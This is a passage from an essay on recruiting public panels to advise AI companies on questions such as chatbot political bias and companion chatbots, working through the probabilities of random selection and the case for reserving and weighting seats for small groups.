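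For an AI company, Republicans may be the most obvious group to include on a panel about political bias. Without Republican members, other Republicans would have reason to dismiss the panel, whatever it recommended. This holds even though those members might add little new information, since Republicans' complaint that chatbots lean left is well known. In a study of 31 democracies, Schwindt-Bayer and Mishler found that women's presence in legislatures increased people's sense that the system was legitimate. But Mansbridge agrees with the political scientist Katherine Tate that Black constituents feel better represented by Black legislators without becoming more trusting of the political system. Similarly, a panel might persuade Republicans that it was fair without persuading them to trust the company.

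### What a random panel of 40 would look like

Random selection gives everyone the same chance of a seat, but a small group can still end up with none. About 5% of internet-using American adults have turned to AI for companionship when lonely. If an organizer picks 40 people at random from a population in which a group makes up 5%, the panel will include two members of that group on average, but there is a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) that it will include none.

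Three members are enough for some disagreement within the group. To find the chance of getting at least three, we subtract the chances of getting none, one or two:

- None: 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.13
- Exactly one: 40 × 0.05 × 0.95³⁹ = 0.27
- Exactly two: 780 × 0.05² × 0.95³⁸ = 0.28 (there are 780 ways to pick two people out of 40)

These add up to 0.68, which leaves a 32% chance of three or more. The table gives the same calculation for groups of other sizes.

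| Group's share of the population | Average number on the panel | Chance of none | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | 45% | 5% |
| 5% | 2 | 13% | 32% |
| 10% | 4 | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 8 | Under 1% | 99% |

A random draw will therefore usually give large groups such as Democrats, Catholics or graduates enough members for a discussion, though their exact numbers will vary and an organizer may want to fix them before a vote. A random draw is unreliable for including people in unusual circumstances, who matter most when the question is unsettled. Making the panel bigger helps, but it is expensive. The organizer needs 59 people for a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 5% of the population, and 124 for the same chance of including at least three.

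Reserving three of the 40 seats is simpler. It gives the group 7.5% of the votes, more than its share, but the organizer can correct this by weighting each of the three votes at two-thirds and each of the other 37 at 1.03. The three members can still speak as much as anyone else.

Three members also can't provide every benefit Mansbridge describes. With five tables of eight, the organizer can seat the three together so they can support each other and develop ideas, or spread them out so more tables hear from them. They could also start at one table and move to separate ones later.

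Organizers can't reserve seats for every group. On a 40-person panel, three seats for each of ten groups would take up 30 places, unless some people belonged to more than one group. Mansbridge argues that which groups need seats depends on the decision, in answer to critics of descriptive representation who have long asked why left-handers or redheads shouldn't have seats too. Being housebound or recently widowed is relevant to a panel on companion chatbots, unlike having red hair, and a panel on AI in hiring would need different people.

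Some of the people with the most relevant experience may also turn down a seat. A housebound person may not be able to travel, and someone in a romance with a chatbot may not want to say so in front of 39 strangers. Salkin accepts that an outsider may speak for a group when speaking for themselves would be too burdensome for its members or would force them to reveal something that exposes them to serious harm. An organizer could let some members attend by video, or have someone read out anonymous statements from users.
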